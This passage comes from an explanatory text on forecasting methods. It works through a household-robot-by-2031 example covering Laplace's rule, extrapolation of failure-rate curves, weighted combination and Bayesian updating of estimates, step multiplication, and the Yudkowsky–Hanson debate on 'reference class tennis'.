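Davidson also points out that the method puts too much probability on the next few years, because it ignores how far today's systems are from the goal. Suppose a forecaster is sure that nobody will meet the criteria in 2027 or 2028. There would then be 36 years without success and only three years left in which it could happen, so the estimate that counts from 1992 would fall from 12.5 to 7.5 percent.

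The rest of the example uses 12.5 percent as the slow estimate. That is high for someone who counts from 1992 and accepts Davidson's class, and low for someone who applies Laplace's rule from 2022.

### Extending a curve to a threshold

Counting years is the wrong tool, Davidson notes, when people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are moving, as they could with the number of transistors on a chip. For a household robot, the natural measure is the failure rate. Suppose robots now fail at 10 percent of chores in unfamiliar homes, which is an invented figure, and that the rate halves every *h* years. After *t* years it is

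10% × 2^(−t/h)

Cutting the rate from 10 percent to 0.1 percent is a hundredfold reduction, which takes log₂(100) = 6.64 halvings. If the rate halves every year, that takes 6.6 years and the robot isn't ready by the deadline. If it halves every six months, that takes 3.3 years and the robot is ready in the spring of 2030. To meet the deadline, the rate has to halve at least once about every nine months.

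Nobody knows how fast robots' failure rates fall in unfamiliar homes, and the robot-learning results suggest very different rates. Generalist AI cut failures 36-fold in five months on tasks it chose, which is about one halving a month. In Xiaomi's tests in new rooms, the last doubling of data removed only about a fifth of failures. If data doubles every six months and each doubling removes a fifth of the remaining failures, the failure rate takes about 19 months to halve.

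The forecaster therefore has to spread the probability over several halving times. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Time for failures to halve | Time from 10% to 0.1% | Threshold reached | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 years | Summer 2028 | 15% |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | Spring 2030 | 35% |
| 9 months | 5.0 years | Late 2031 | 20% |
| 12 months | 6.6 years | Summer 2033 | 20% |
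| 18 months | 10.0 years | Late 2036 | 10% |

The first three rows meet the deadline, so the curve method gives 15 + 35 + 20 = 70 percent.

The 70 percent figure could easily change, because in the nine-month row the robot reaches the threshold only just before the deadline. Xiaomi's best model failed about 21 percent of the time in new rooms. If that is a better starting point than 10 percent, the failure rate has to halve about once more, the robot misses the deadline in that row, and the probability falls to 50 percent. The table also assumes that the failure rate keeps halving at a steady pace. The best fusion results improved steadily for three decades and then stopped improving, and a one-in-ten chance of a similar stall would cut the 70 percent to 63.

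### Combining the two estimates

A forecaster who isn't sure which method to trust can give each a weight, with the two weights adding up to 100 percent, and take the weighted average. With equal weights, the result is

0.5 × 12.5% + 0.5 × 70% = 41%

A forecaster who uses equal weights thinks household robots are as likely to follow the slow record as the curve. The next table keeps the weights equal and varies the two estimates.

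| Slow estimate | Curve estimate of 50% | Curve estimate of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% (75-year wait, from 1992) | 27% | 37% |
| 12.5% (Laplace's rule, from 1992) | 31% | 41% |
| 50% (Laplace's rule, from 2022) | 50% | 60% |

The most pessimistic pair of inputs gives a probability of 27 percent, and the most optimistic pair gives 60 percent. That range is wide, but it excludes near-certainty and near-impossibility, the positions people usually take in public.

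### Updating the weights

New evidence should change the weight on each approach according to how well that approach predicted it. The forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability of the evidence if that approach is right, then rescales the weights so they add up to 100 percent.

Suppose that independent testers try out robots in unfamiliar homes at the end of 2027, and the best one fails at fewer than 5 percent of chores. Suppose also that this result had a 60 percent chance if the curve is right and a 20 percent chance if the slow record is right. Both figures are invented. The result is three times likelier under the curve, so the weights become

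- slow record: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescales to 25 percent
- curve: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which rescales to 75 percent

The combined forecast rises to 0.25 × 12.5% + 0.75 × 70% = 56%.

If the best robot does worse than that, the weight on the slow record rises to 67 percent, because a bad result had a 40 percent chance under the curve and an 80 percent chance under the slow record. The forecast then falls to 32 percent. Before the test, a good result has a 40 percent chance overall, so the average forecast after the test is 40 percent of 56 plus 60 percent of 32, or about 41 percent, the same as the current forecast. These two forecasts must match, so a forecaster who expects the next year's news to raise the estimate should raise it now.

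This example holds both estimates fixed for simplicity, but another year without a product would also lower the slow estimate to 10 percent, since four years would be left after 35 without success. A forecaster must also avoid using the same evidence twice. If this year's laundry videos are the reason the curve started with a weight of 50 percent, a forecaster can't also use them to raise that weight.

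Davidson uses the same procedure to choose between versions of the slow method, reducing the weight of any version under which the failures so far were unlikely. Laplace's rule, started in 2022, gave only a 20 percent chance of four years without a household robot, while the version with a 75-year wait gave 95 percent. If the two versions began with equal weights, Laplace's rule now has a weight of 17 percent, and together they give about a 14 percent chance of success by the end of 2031. So even a forecaster who insists on starting in 2022 has reason to end up close to 12.5 percent.

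### Multiplying the steps

Some forecasters instead list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) split the arrival of AI that does most human work for less than $25 an hour into ten steps. They gave a 60 percent chance that people would invent cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying all ten probabilities gave 0.4 percent.

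They admit that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always give a low answer. That answer is too low if the list leaves out other routes to the goal, or if the forecaster forgets that success at one step makes success at later steps more likely. They argue that they avoided both mistakes.

For the household robot, made-up probabilities might be 60 percent for good enough hands, 60 percent for reliability, 70 percent for an acceptable price, 80 percent for safety approval and 70 percent for going on sale in time. Their product is 14 percent. Adding ten points to every step doubles it to 28 percent, so small, defensible differences of opinion produce very different forecasts.

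The list is still useful as a check on the curve, because the curve's 70 percent estimate covers only reliability. If a reliable robot has, say, a 70 percent chance of also being affordable, approved and on sale by the deadline, the curve estimate falls to 49 percent and the equally weighted forecast falls to 31 percent.

### Reference class tennis

A critic can say that this arithmetic only hides a choice, since each side can pick the reference class that gives the answer it wants. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, an essay about AI that improves itself. One writer had dismissed the idea of such AI by grouping it with past beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to the arrival of farming and industry, and predicted an economy that would double every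 week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would compare it to the origin of life. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that the right class had been obvious.

He accepts that past cases can settle a forecast when there are many of them and they are alike. A student who planned to finish three assignments about ten days early, but finished each a day or two before the deadline, will probably do the same with the next one. Fusion plants, synthetic cells and household robots are not alike in this way, so their slow record is closer to an analogy than to a sample. *Taboo "Outside View"* recommends dropping the term, partly because people use it to give analogies more authority than they deserve.

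Hanson replied in the comments that he had never meant to end the discussion. He thought inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that people should compare how well their categories have worked before. Yudkowsky preferred to drop the labels, list the past events themselves, and judge how much we can learn from them about the new case.

Hanson's suggestion is easier to apply to robots, because a reference class that predicts badly loses weight. For that to happen, each side has to use its class to assign probabilities to events in the next year or two, such as the test at the end of 2027. Someone who puts household robots in a class with fusion should be willing to call a failure rate below 5 percent by then unlikely. If both sides give it 60 percent, the result won't help settle the dispute.

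### Rates from before capable AI

Those who trust the curve can also object that every rate in the slow record comes from research done without capable AI. For example, another of Davidson's reference classes is notable mathematical conjectures. In the past, an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, but that figure comes from mathematicians working without AI.

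Davidson's framework can partly allow for this by counting effort instead of years. Each trial is then a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far. If research grows at 4.3 percent a year, the average for US researchers between 1930 and 2014, the forecast is the same as when counting years. Faster growth means more trials per year. For AGI by 2036, counting research effort raised his central estimate from 4 to 8 percent, and counting the computing power used to train the largest systems raised it to 15 percent.

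Suppose that work on household robots grew at the ordinary pace until 2022 and has grown by 18 percent a year since, an invented rate. Each recent year then counts as about four ordinary ones, so the count from 1992 becomes 46 trials, with another 20 by the end of 2031. The probability rises from 4.4 to 14 percent using Davidson's 75-year wait, now treated as 75 trials, and from 12.5 to 30 percent using Laplace's rule. If AI systems do much of the research by 2030, effort could grow much faster than 18 percent a year, but some of it would be wasted unless laboratories could also run more tests on real robots.

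The objection is therefore a reason to raise the slow estimate, but not to ignore the record. A forecaster who raises the slow estimate because of AI, and then gives the curve more weight for the same reason, is counting AI twice.

### One number for two different futures

The 41 percent forecast is an average of two scenarios, neither of which gives a chance close to 41 percent. If the curve is right, the chance is 70 percent, and the middle estimate for a reliable robot is the spring of 2030. If the slow record is right, the chance is 12.5 percent, and Laplace's rule doesn't reach even odds until 2061. Averaging the two dates gives the mid-2040s, which matches neither estimate.

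A forecaster betting at fixed odds needs only the 41 percent figure. A home-care agency deciding how many people to train needs both estimates and their weights. If it plans for a moderate number of robots, it may have too many staff if robots become common and far too few if they don't. It would do better to train people on contracts short enough to change after the 2027 test, which would move the forecast to 56 or 32 percent.

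The two futures may also be mixed. A robot might empty dishwashers reliably in 2029 and still be unable to fold a basket of unfamiliar clothes in 2040. The answer in 2031 would then be no under the written criteria, even though the curve had predicted most of the chores correctly. Forecasting each chore separately would capture this and show the agency which parts of its work are likely to change first.
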